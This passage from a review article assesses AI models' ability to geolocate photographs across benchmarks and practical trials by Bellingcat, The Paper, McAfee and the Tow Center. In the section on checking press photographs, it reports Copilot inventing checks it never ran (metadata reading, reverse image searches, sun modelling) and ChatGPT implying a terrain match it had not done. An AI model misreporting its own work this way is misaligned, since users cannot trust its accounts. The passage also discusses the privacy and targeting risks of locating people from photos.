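| Six volunteers, from beginners to intermediate players | Street View, free to move | Median 996 km |
| GeoGuessr's Champion Division | Street View, free to move | Median 151 km |
| Better of two World Cup finalists | Street View, one minute per round | 70 km (from the average score) |

Jay and colleagues tested eight volunteers, including the researchers themselves. *GeoAgent* used six volunteers as its human reference and describes modern VLMs as well above the human baseline. That is true for those six, whose individual mean errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, but the result does not show how VLMs compare with experts.

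### Social media pictures and plain streets

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, shows how strongly accuracy depends on the type of photograph. They tested 25 models on four sets of images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the most precise on all four:

| Images | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat: pictures like those on social media | 61.0% within 1 km |
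| IM2GPS: 237 varied Flickr photographs | 23.2% within 1 km |
| IM2GPS3k: 3,000 varied Flickr photographs | 19.1% within 1 km |
| OSV5: 500 random street views | 11.6% within 100 km |

The last row uses a different radius. A circle with a 100 km radius has 10,000 times the area of one with a 1 km radius, so the figures of 61% for social media pictures and 11.6% for plain streets greatly understate the drop in accuracy.

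The 61% that GPT-4.1, an older model, reached on GPTGeoChat is also far above the 23.7% that Mythos Preview reached on Anthropic's photographs. The GPTGeoChat pictures are much easier to place exactly, so the higher score almost certainly doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 is the better model.

Grainge and colleagues suggest that VLMs are better at identifying "people-centric environments" than locations in general. A simpler explanation is that about 85% of the GPTGeoChat pictures contain text. A café with a visible name is easy to locate with or without people in the picture. About half of the pictures are also from the United States, where models tend to do well. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because the image sets differ in all these ways at once.

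The 61% is also uncertain. Every percentage for GPTGeoChat in the paper is a whole number, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 of its 1,000 pictures. If so, the margin of error would be about ten points either way.

GPT-4o placed only 6.2% of the OSV5 street-view images within 100 km of where they were taken. This is surprisingly low, given that half of its guesses on Street View images in Jay and colleagues' test were within 216 km. Part of the difference may be because Jay and colleagues chose places near cities, whereas OSV5 includes many rural areas.

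Newer agents have since done better than this on street scenes. Mao and colleagues also selected 80 Street View locations themselves, from city centres to rural roads, leaving out any whose first view showed a famous landmark. Opus 4.8's median score on these was 4,984 points, equivalent to an error of about 5 km. Opus 4.8 could look around, which the models in the 2025 tests could not, but the improvement is too large for that alone to explain.

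The same goes for other results from that period, including o1's median error of 183 km in Jay and colleagues' test. In *Mission: Impossible*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) judged that VLMs' accuracy was often low in absolute terms. Their own system, ETHAN, which makes a model reason step by step, won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games and placed 28.7% of images within 1 km. The latter share is higher than Mythos Preview's, but the two systems were tested on different pictures, so the figures don't show which is better.

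### What looking around adds

An agent in Street View can turn towards a sign or move to the next corner. It can't do this with a holiday photograph, which is a single frame that somebody else chose, so its accuracy in Street View may overstate how well it could locate the photograph.

Jay and colleagues found that models located photographs more accurately when they could request more views from the same spot. By the fifth guess, the mean error had fallen by 28.1% for GPT-4o and 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 14.3% for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model.

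*GeoAgent* (August 2026) compares several ways of choosing which views the model sees, using 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. In one condition, the model sees four fixed views that cover the full circle around the camera. In another, it can take up to eight actions, such as turning, moving forward or submitting its guess. In a third, a program randomly chooses the same number of actions for it.

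Models did much better when they chose their own actions than when the program chose them at random. For the five general-purpose models, the mean error was between 466 and 1,079 km lower. Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because it can use up actions on views of sky and pavement. The advantage over the four fixed views was less consistent. The mean error fell from 1,447 km to 1,099 km for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it rose from 777 km to 900 km for GPT-5 Mini and also rose for Llama 4 Scout.

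Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 39.5% of the time with four fixed views and 50.1% of the time when it chose its own, a useful gain of 10.6 percentage points. Its median error fell 24-fold, from 118.5 km to 5.0 km, but this overstates the improvement. Every location in the test lies within two miles of a city's central coordinates, and the software turns the name that a model gives into coordinates. A model that names the right city therefore usually lands within a few kilometres, while one that names the wrong city can be hundreds of kilometres off. Once about half of the answers were right, the median dropped to the distance of a correct answer.

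Further views usually brought a model closer if its first guess was roughly right, but if the first guess was far off, the model tended to stay wrong, and removing the limit of eight actions didn't help. The median error of the first guess was 847 km in rounds where the model eventually named the right city and 2,341 km in rounds where it didn't. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but some of the missed locations may have been harder, which would make both the first and last guesses worse.

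The strongest agents seem to need little exploration. In Mao and colleagues' test, 9 of 13 models scored higher on the championship rounds when they couldn't move, mainly because they stopped running out of steps. In a typical round without movement, Opus 4.8 looked at only about 31% of its surroundings. That is still nearly three times the 11% that one frame covers at the default zoom, so it saw more than a holiday photograph would show.

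The researchers also cut off the top or bottom half of every view. Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its usual score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Much of the weaker agents' drop in score came from tilting the camera towards the missing half until they ran out of steps. A model given a single uploaded photograph has no camera to tilt, so these percentages reflect how agents behave more than how much information half a picture contains.

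### Differences between regions

*VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,200 Street View images, and one part of the test covered 60 of the world's most populous cities. The paper counted a city as developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires. On average, the models named the right city for 48.8% of images from developed cities and 41.7% of images from the others. Accuracy differed more by population, at 52.4% for cities of more than ten million people and 38.5% for the smaller ones.

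LLaVA, the weakest model, was 12.5 points less accurate in developing cities, while the gap for Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 0.8 points. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of 8.6 points in naming the country. Since all 60 cities are large, the test probably understates the difference between a famous capital and a small town in a poor country.

Another part of the test used the ten most populous cities in each of six countries. The models named the right city for 41.0% of images from the United States and 10.7% of those from Nigeria. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 43.7% of the Nigerian images, although only 10% came from Lagos, and it never named some of the other cities. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" for 60.3% of the Brazilian images.

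As with the better-known Stags Head, some preference for the largest city is reasonable, but the strategy had no advantage on this test, which had equal numbers of images from each city. In ordinary use, it would raise a model's overall accuracy but misplace almost every photograph from a smaller Nigerian city such as Uyo.

*From Pixels to Places* (2025) also reports that models did better in North America, Western Europe and Australia than in regions with less data. Qian and colleagues (2025) found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others.

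Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap persists but depends on whether models can choose their own views of the scene. *GeoAgent* compares six models' performance on cities in developed and developing regions. With four fixed views, five of the models had clearly larger mean errors in developing regions, by 683 to 1,936 km. When the models could choose their own views, the difference remained clear for only two. The paper's text and chart conflict on the direction of some gaps in country and city accuracy, so the distances are safer to rely on. Poor images don't seem to be the cause, because the Street View images from developing regions were slightly newer and just as sharp.

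Accuracy is also higher in better-known cities. With four fixed views, Gemini 3.0 Flash's average accuracy was 71.5% in the most visited cities and 47.3% in the least visited. The least visited group includes places in rich countries, such as Inuvik in northern Canada, so wealth alone does not explain the gap.

A shortage of training data is the most obvious possible cause of the gap in accuracy. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examines the captions in large collections of images used to train VLMs. The number of captions that mentioned a country was strongly correlated (0.82) with the size of its economy. African countries appeared in 3.8% of captions that named a place and South American countries in 1.8%. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it. Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoBiaset* that ordinary benchmarks can't show which details a model relies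 on, because buildings, clothing and people's appearance all vary together from place to place.

Even where models are imprecise, they may still encode the approximate region. When Locatelli and colleagues predicted coordinates from the numbers that VLMs compute internally, the predictions for Africa and South America were often far from the exact spot but generally in the right part of the world.

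These results don't show how large the gap is for the strongest models. Anthropic sampled its photographs by continent but reports only combined results. *GeoAgent* mostly tested smaller and cheaper models, and *GeoGuesser Bench* doesn't break down its strong agents' results by wealth. Even with an overall median error of 37 km, the median error in West Africa could be much larger.

### Photographs that models may have seen in training

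Benchmarks often use public photographs, and companies train models on public photographs. *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that the overlap may inflate results.

YFCC100M has been public for years, so Anthropic ran a second test with images from after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Anthropic reports a similar distribution of results, which makes memorised pictures an unlikely explanation for the low errors.

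Mao and colleagues faced a related problem, because broadcasters had shown the championship rounds to the public and models could have learned the answers. However, 19 of the 23 models did better on the 80 locations that the researchers had picked themselves, and the models ranked almost identically on both sets. These results suggest that memorisation didn't help much, although the championship rounds may be harder, which could hide a small benefit.

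The most direct way to check whether models rely on memorised images is to test them on new photographs. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) compared models' accuracy on 270 newly photographed scenes in Seoul with their accuracy on Street View images of the city. The results were mixed, but most models were more accurate on the new photographs at distances of 0.1 km and 20 km, probably because the pictures were sharper and the text in them was easier to read. If the models had relied mainly on memorised images, the new photographs should have been consistently harder.

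Training and test images are harder to keep separate by location than by picture. Haas and colleagues found that between 58% and 77% of the images in each of four standard benchmarks were taken within 100 metres of a photograph in the Flickr collection that they and others used for training. The share was 8% in a benchmark made of Street View images. A high score on the first four therefore mainly shows that a system can locate places people often photograph. It is a weaker guide to how well the system would locate a picture taken in somebody's back garden.

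Some benchmarks try to keep training and test locations apart. *Pinpoint* (2026) notes that in OSV-5M, a collection of street-level images, no test image is within 1 km of a training image. This keeps a comparison fair only if every system was trained on OSV-5M alone. Commercial VLMs are trained on much of the web, and their developers rarely say which pictures were included.

Training and test data can also overlap by photographer. If one person's holiday pictures are in both, a system may learn to recognize that person's camera, habits or travels instead of the place. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that this kind of leakage changes which geolocation systems rank highest.

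### Selected pictures and forced answers

Like Hays and Efros, Anthropic removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as close-ups and vector art, so the results are better than they would be on a person's whole camera roll.

If a fifth of a person's photos are close-ups of food or blank walls that no model can place, a model that places 23.7% of the other photos within 1 km does so for 19.0% of the whole collection. The median error can change much more. The unlocatable photos make up the worst fifth of the results, so the median for the whole collection is the 62.5th percentile of error among the locatable photos. If errors rise steeply above the median, it could increase from 37 km to several hundred.

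Mao and colleagues dropped locations with famous landmarks in the first view, which made their test harder than a typical set of holiday photographs. For questions about the street, city, state or country, however, they chose places with useful clues nearby. The five best models named the right country for 81.5% to 88.9% of those questions, but the right street for only three to five of 11.

How a test handles missing answers can matter as much as the choice of pictures. Most benchmarks require a location for every image. Grainge and colleagues asked models for a "speculative guess" at every level from the country to the exact location, but some still refused or left out the coordinates. OpenAI's o3 gave no usable coordinates for 33.1% of images on average, and o4-mini for 61.4%. Even so, o3 had the best average accuracy at naming cities and countries. On the social media pictures, it placed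 only 37% within 1 km, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1, and its missing coordinates may account for much of that difference.

*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) counts an invalid answer as an error of 20,015 km, about half the earth's circumference. Under that rule, a model that has an average error of 500 km on its valid answers, but gives no valid answer for one picture in twenty, would have a mean error of about 1,476 km, though its median error would barely change.

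*GeoGuesser Bench* scores a missing answer as zero. Across all 23 models, 45.7% of the championship rounds ended with no points, mostly because the agent declined to answer or ran out of steps. Claude Fable 5 scored zero in 18 of its 42 rounds. In the other 24 it averaged 4,937 points, more than the finalists' 4,770, but it may have answered only the easier rounds, so the higher average doesn't show that it is better than the finalists.

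The scoring also penalizes cautious answers. An answer of "Kenya or Uganda" is marked wrong even if the photograph is from Kenya, so a model that has correctly narrowed a scene to two countries scores better by naming one without mentioning the other. Benchmarks with this rule can measure how often a model's best guess is right, but not whether the model can distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

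## Trials in practical use

*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by the fact-checking desk of the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), describes how journalists manually confirm where a picture was taken. They compare its buildings, roads and landforms with satellite maps until these features match at one set of coordinates. This is slow, so professionals have been testing whether models can do part of the job.

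### Bellingcat's three rounds

Bellingcat is an investigative group that works from public sources such as social media posts and satellite images. In 2023 it tried chatbots from OpenAI and Google, which struggled to locate pictures, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). In June 2025 it began new tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs. The photographs came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside, and some had no recognisable features. Bellingcat gave them to 20 models and compared the answers with those from Google Lens, a reverse image search. A few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, and the other models did worse.

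Accounts of this round name different winners. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), Bellingcat's report on its third round, names "GPT 4o-mini". GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a repost of the article Bellingcat published two months after the first round, repeatedly names o4-mini-high. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) lists o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high as the models that beat Google Lens. The winner was almost certainly o4-mini-high. GPT-4o mini is an older and weaker model, and the 2026 article probably mixed up the two similar names.

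For the second round, in August 2025, Bellingcat dropped five photographs that it had since published and added four newer systems, including GPT-5 and Google's AI Mode. It scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or a trail). AI Mode did best. GPT-5, though newer than o4-mini-high, did considerably worse, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. For a photograph of a street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the right street, while GPT-5 Thinking gave the wrong country.

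One photograph in that round showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models had identified the right country, but many placed the photograph in Scheveningen, a seaside town that also has a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so the dunes were evidence against that answer. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the photograph in France, and only AI Mode identified the right town.

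The third round, in October 2026, was harder. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photographs that nobody had published online, and required a single pair of coordinates for each. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, the open-weight model Kimi, and two specialised systems, GeoSeer and GeoCLIP. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km of where they were taken, and the best put more than half within 25 km.

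Ten out of 52 is 19%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 32% because there were so few photographs. This is consistent with the 23.7% within 1 km that Anthropic reported for its best model on a much larger set. A few answers were missing. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photographs as unsuitable for geolocation, Mistral's model refused one for lack of information, Kimi gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another.

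Postma and Ramalho conclude that models have improved markedly. Bellingcat changed both the photographs and the scoring across the three rounds, so the results can't be used to measure the size of the improvement. But the third round had harder photographs and stricter scoring, so these changes are unlikely to explain the improvement.

### The Mean Log Score

Bellingcat scored the third round with the GeoGuessr score and the Mean Log Score. Postma and Ramalho devised the second measure because the GeoGuessr score barely changes over the last few kilometres, which matter a great deal to an investigator. The Mean Log Score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the distance error, so cutting the error from 500 km to 50 km earns as many points as cutting it from 5 km to 500 metres.

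A simple version shows the effect. Suppose that an error of 10 metres earns 100 points and an error of 10,000 km earns none (these end points are invented). With d in kilometres, the score for one photograph is then

score = 100 × (4 − log₁₀ d) / 6

For the photograph from Chania, it gives these results:

| Distance error | GeoGuessr score (of 5,000) | Example log score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 72 |
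| 5 km | 4,983 | 55 |
| 200 km | 4,373 | 28 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 | 12 |

Moving the guess from the suburb to the street behind the harbour adds 0.3% of the available points on the GeoGuessr scale and 17% on the logarithmic one.

Averaging log scores also penalises large misses less than averaging GeoGuessr scores does. Suppose one model is 100 metres off on one photograph and 1,000 km off on another, while a second model is 10 km off on both. Their average log scores are equal, but their average GeoGuessr scores are about 3,779 and 4,967. An investigator might well prefer the first model because it located one photograph almost exactly, but only if they could tell which of its two answers was the good one. Neither score measures whether they could.

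### The Paper's ten photographs

In November 2026, The Paper ran a smaller test with tools that its readers could use. Its staff collected ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, removed the coordinates and gave every tool the same prompt. Four of the tools were general chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Doubao, and a DeepSeek model with web search. The other two were GeoSeer and Geo-Sleuth, an open-source program that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

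The median error was 0.39 km for ChatGPT, 0.63 km for Geo-Sleuth, 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth each placed six photographs within 1 km and seven within 25 km, while Gemini and DeepSeek each placed five within 25 km. Yet GeoSeer and Doubao had the highest total GeoGuessr scores. They were less precise on most photographs, but their results were more consistent across different kinds of scene.

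ChatGPT's median error is far below the 151 km that The Paper used as the comparison figure for GeoGuessr's top division. But the median doesn't reflect how bad its four worst answers were. Six out of ten is also compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 80%. The Paper ran each photograph only once and warns that chance may have affected the results. ChatGPT could also search the web, which GeoGuessr players can't do during a game.

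Several of the chatbots used search. For a photograph of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a pier and then found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from a lens-shaped cloud, which forms when strong, moist wind crosses mountains. The Paper's checkers use both search and reasoning from visual clues. They find search faster when a picture shows something man-made, but warn that if the first guess is wrong, searching tends to turn up more material for the wrong place.

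Before the test, the checkers ranked the photographs by how hard they expected each to be. A street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop sign, was the easiest, and a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya was the hardest. The tools' combined scores followed a different order. All six tools placed a photograph from Spain within 1 km of its true location, although the checkers had ranked it in the middle. The Los Angeles street was not generally hard for the tools, but it came seventh because Gemini placed it in Japan, an error that lost it nearly 5,000 of a possible 30,000 points.

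### McAfee's travel photographs

McAfee, a company that sells security software, reported a much higher figure. Its *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (2026) describes a test of two free models run on the company's own computers. On 21,236 travel images from public collections, Google's Gemma3 27B was right 87% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 30B 91%.

An answer counted as correct if it named the right city and country. The images already had labels, and a reviewer settled cases such as whether Vatican City should count as Rome. McAfee's technology chief later described the result more loosely, saying that 91% of the images contained "some clue" to the location (ABC7 Chicago, *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn*, 2026). The company's stricter written definition is the better one to use.

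McAfee has a commercial reason to make the risk sound large, since the same page advertises its scam detector. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but the choice of images probably raised it. The company found that photographs were easier to place when they showed famous landmarks, popular destinations or signs, and harder when they showed generic beaches, rural roads or hotel rooms. Public collections of travel images are likely to contain many famous views, and the models may have seen some of the images in training.

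McAfee also collected 102 photographs that its staff had never posted, and had employees try their own pictures on ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. It reports that accuracy fell in the employees' trial, "but not by much", and gives no percentage. The three examples it published are all successes. In one, Claude correctly traced a close-up of tulips to the Keukenhof gardens in the Netherlands, though Keukenhof is a sensible first guess for almost any picture of massed tulips.

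The results of the three tests look less contradictory side by side:

| Test | Photographs | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, Qwen3 VL 30B | 21,236 public travel images | Right city and country | 91% |
| McAfee, Gemma3 27B | The same images | Right city and country | 87% |
| The Paper, ChatGPT | 10 from colleagues' phones | Within 25 km | 70% |
| The Paper, ChatGPT | The same photographs | Within 1 km | 60% |
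| Bellingcat, best models | 52 unpublished, chosen to be hard | Within 25 km | Over 50% |
| Bellingcat, several models | The same photographs | Within 1 km | At least 19% |

Naming the right city is roughly as demanding as coming within 25 km. By that standard, two small free models were much more accurate on McAfee's images than the leading commercial models were on Bellingcat's. The commercial models were stronger, so the difference must come mainly from the photographs. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* found a similar difference in 2025 between pictures like those on social media and plain street views.

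The results also differed because the tests required different levels of precision. Several of the models in Bellingcat's test placed only about a fifth of the photographs within 1 km, and even 1 km is too coarse for an investigator who has to identify a particular building. McAfee's looser standard is enough for a scammer who wants to mention the city where someone is on holiday. Results for an ordinary camera roll should fall between those of the two tests, depending on how many of the pictures show famous places.

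### Checking press photographs

In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well seven chatbots could verify ten news agency photographs. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and, after its release in August, GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked each one whether the photograph was real, and for its location, date and source. CJR reports that only 14 of 280 answers gave the right location, date and photographer.

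The 5% figure does not measure geolocation alone, because an answer with the right street but the wrong photographer counted as a failure. The chatbots were best at identifying the location, followed by the date and then the photographer. All the models tested are well over a year old. The study is more useful for the kinds of mistakes it found than for this figure.

One photograph showed people walking through floods in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water to identify the correct city and date. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach", and answered Venice, Italy. The words on the shirt were easy to read but weak evidence of location, because a printed shirt, unlike most shop signs, can turn up anywhere in the world.

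Other errors came from the way chatbots searched. Most described the picture in words and then looked for pages that matched the description. One version of ChatGPT mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because the same description fits both. A reverse image search compares the pictures themselves, so it avoids this mistake if a copy of the photograph is online.

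Copilot invented its checks when given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have read the metadata, run several reverse image searches and modelled the position of the sun, and it concluded that the picture showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot with no metadata. The Paper saw a milder case in 2026, when ChatGPT acknowledged after the test that it had not matched the terrain in Google Earth.

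The chatbots helped in some cases. Most read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which led them to the exact location. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told CJR that models sometimes pick out details he might not notice at once, such as vegetation or building styles.

### When people had to describe the picture

These trials all tested models on their own, but an earlier experiment tested people using one. Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, recruited 60 people on a university campus and gave each either Microsoft's Bing search engine or Bing Chat, a chatbot version that ran on ChatGPT. The participants played six rounds of a game like GeoGuessr, with two minutes for each Street View scene. They could move around in the scene but could not search with an image.

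Wazzan and colleagues excluded five people who never used their assigned tool. Of the remaining participants, the 29 in the conventional group averaged 3,189 points out of 5,000, and the 26 in the chatbot group averaged 2,725. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Most of the difference came from the last two rounds, where both groups did badly and the chatbot group did worse.

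The conventional group entered about two short queries a round, often just a name from a sign, and added words as they went. The chatbot group entered about one, usually a full question, and rephrased it if the answer didn't help. Participants said it was hard to work out what to ask the chatbot. With a two-minute limit, each long question also took time that could have gone to another clue.

The chatbot was not shown the scene, so participants had to notice a clue, describe it in words and then judge the reply. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about today's models, which take the picture directly and often run the searches themselves. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat said in April 2025 that the models had "improved dramatically" since the group's 2023 test (quoted in Willison, 2025).

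Turning a picture into words is still difficult, but in some tools the model now has to do it instead of the user. The mistake about the kitchen in Ukraine is one result. In The Paper's test, DeepSeek still converted the picture into search terms, while Doubao tended to compare it directly with known landmarks.

### Superhuman guesses and human checks

Postma and Ramalho ran their test partly in response to Anthropic's claim that its models are approaching superhuman ability. They agree that the leading models can narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions, but found none close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

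The two positions are compatible because they are based on different standards. Anthropic made its comparison with GeoGuessr players, who guess quickly and move on. An investigator may spend hours on one picture and has to produce a match that other people can check. A model can beat the best players at guessing and still be wrong too often for anyone to publish its answers unchecked, and Bellingcat's results support both points. Postma and Ramalho add that Anthropic's test was about military targeting, where an error of a few streets can kill people.

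A model can do much of the searching. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers about 2,000 square kilometres, or one part in 75,000 of the earth's land. That is small enough for an investigator to compare the photograph with satellite images of the area, but the investigator may spend a long time looking in the wrong region if the photograph was taken outside the circle.

The time a model saves depends heavily on how quickly an investigator can reject its bad answers. In a hypothetical case, finding a place from scratch takes ten hours, the model's answer is good half the time, and a good answer cuts the work to one hour. If the investigator needs one hour to reject a bad answer before starting from scratch, the average falls from ten hours to six. If rejecting a bad answer takes six hours, the average is 8.5. If it takes more than nine, using the model is slower on average than working without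 it.

Evidence supplied with an answer can make the answer quicker to check. Geo-Sleuth, for example, reports coordinates, a likely margin of error, matching images and a confidence rating. An investigator can compare the matching images with the photograph. A written list of checks is less useful because a model can write one for something that is not in the photograph, as Copilot did with a cathedral in Moscow.

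## Experiments that change what the picture shows

McAfee's and Bellingcat's results suggest that photographs with landmarks and signs are easier to place than photographs without them. But the two kinds of photograph differ in many other ways, so researchers have to hide a sign and ask the model again to find out what the sign contributes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names the right city for 60% of photographs with a shop sign and 30% of photographs without one. The sign seems to be worth 30 percentage points. Most shop signs hang in town centres, though, where a photograph also shows buses, street lamps and well-known buildings. If researchers paint over the signs and the model still gets 50% right, the signs account for 10 of the 30 points, and the other 20 come from the kind of scene. The better measure is therefore

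effect of a clue = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the same photographs without the clue

Even this measures the clue's effect only when the other clues are present. Painting over the phone code on the café sign in Chania would not change the model's guess if the next sign named the town.

### Sorting photographs by their main clue

Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) used the weaker design in *TimeSpot*. They collected 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, mostly avoiding landmarks and scenes full of text, and recorded the main geographic clue in each. Architecture was the main clue in 355 photographs, plants and natural landscape in 354, mountains or coast in 295, and road signs or language in 236.

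When the main clue was architecture, GPT-5-mini named the right country for 79.2% of the photographs, compared with 68.3% for the whole collection. But it placed only 47.0% of the architecture group within 200 km of their true location, so for at least 32% of the group it had the right country but was more than 200 km off. Building styles may differ more between countries than between towns in the same country. Country size also matters, because a fifth of the whole collection comes from the United States or Russia, where a guess can be in the right country and still be thousands of kilometres off.

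Models did worse when a photograph's main clue was natural than when it was a building. Even strong models placed fewer than 40% of the photographs with natural clues within 200 km of the true location, and small ones placed almost none. This doesn't show how much the buildings themselves helped, because photographs of buildings mostly come from towns and so also contain kerbs, cars and lettering, which a single label for the main clue doesn't record.

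Wasi and colleagues also asked for the time of day, which depends heavily on reading the light. The best model came within an hour for 33.7% of photographs, compared with 57.9% for geography and geology graduates. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct country more often than the same graduates, 77.3% to 67.9%. Models seem to use shadows and the sun's height less effectively than people do, so light may contribute little to the places they name.

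The labels themselves can be unreliable. *From Pixels to Places* asked each model whether a picture contained a landmark, and found that most models were more likely to name the correct city when they reported one. But Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of the pictures, compared with 41.77% for the other models, so its label gave almost no information about the picture.

*Not Where You Think* sorts clues by how precisely the model placed the photograph. When Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km, its reasoning text mentioned signs in 69.2% of cases. When it found only the rough location, the most common clues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%). This fits the idea that text supports exact answers, while scene cues support approximate ones. But the researchers left out photographs the model badly misplaced, and signs may be just as common in those.

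### Hiding the text

*From Pixels to Places*, which counted landmarks, also tested what happens without visible text, including signs, shop names and number plates. One set of test pictures contains street scenes from 123 countries, and the other contains photographs that Google Maps users took of restaurants, hotels, parks and similar places in the United States.

| Pictures | Model | Right city, with text | Right city, without text | Relative fall | Median error |
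|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global streets | o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 48% | 3.7 km → 186.9 km |
| Global streets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 57% | 2.6 km → 110.6 km |
| US businesses and parks | o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 28% | 192.3 km → 248.7 km |
| US businesses and parks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 23% | 146.3 km → 167.1 km |

The paper describes the fall on global streets as 22% to 28%, but its table shows that these are percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost about half of their correct answers. The relative fall on the American pictures was 23% to 28%, so anyone who read the first figure as a relative fall would wrongly conclude that text mattered equally in both sets.

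The jump in median error on global streets looks more dramatic than the change in accuracy, for the same reason as in *GeoAgent*. Nearly half of the answers were in the right city, so a moderate loss of accuracy was enough to make the median answer a wrong one.

Text probably helped more on global streets because its language alone can rule out most countries. In one example from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the words "BERGA FASĀDES" on a gable, recognised them as Latvian, and correctly placed the picture in Riga. English signs narrow the location very little within the United States, and many signs in the American pictures carry the name of a chain, which fits every town with a branch. Some of the American pictures also show interiors, though Gemini 2.5 Pro classed only 522 of the 2,929 as indoor. The models also started with lower accuracy on the American set, so they had less to lose.

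It is unclear what the researchers compared. They call the test text masking, but they describe comparing performance on images "with and without these cues", which could mean two different groups of images. The figures fit both readings. If there were two groups, o3's two scores would average to its 42.0% accuracy on the full set of global streets if about four-fifths of the images contained text, and the same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a similar share. Streets without text may also be harder to locate, in which case a comparison of two groups would overstate the effect of the text.

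In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) ran a test without this ambiguity and found a much smaller effect. They blurred the text that a detection program found in 500 dashcam pictures from 18 European cities. The share that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within 10 km fell from 74.4% to 70.0%, and the share within 0.5 km from 40.2% to 37.6%.

Several things could explain the gap between the two results. The detector may have missed some of the text, and a blurred sign keeps its shape and colour. A dashcam also records a long stretch of street, so plenty of other evidence remains. The pictures come from Cityscapes, which has been public since 2016, so the model may have recognised some of them from training.

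Jin and colleagues also ran a comparison that targeted no particular clue, which may be the most useful part of the test. They replaced a random 10% of the pixels in each picture with values from a blurred copy. This cut the share of guesses within 0.5 km from 40.2% to 28.0%, a far larger drop than blurring the text had caused. Damage of any kind can make a picture harder to place, so a fall in accuracy after an edit isn't all due to the missing clue.

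### Removing text, vehicles, plants and sky

An experiment can allow for this by making a second edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did so in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* They tested CLIP, whose image encoder some VLMs use. CLIP doesn't write answers, so they had it sort Street View images into eight parts of greater Los Angeles, such as Hollywood, Pasadena and Long Beach. It was right 39.0% of the time without extra training and 75.9% to 82.1% of the time after they retrained the encoder, depending on the method.

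They then removed one type of clue at a time (text, vehicles, vegetation or sky) and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels. For each removal, they made another version of the picture with a random area of the same number of pixels removed. Without this control, vegetation and sky would look important just because they cover so much of a picture. A type of clue matters to the extent that removing it has a larger effect than removing the random area.

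The measure was the share of answers that changed, whether for better or worse. For one of the retrained versions the results were:

| Removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Vegetation | 7.9% |
| Sky | 5.7% |
| Vehicles | 1.9% |
| Text | 1.8% |

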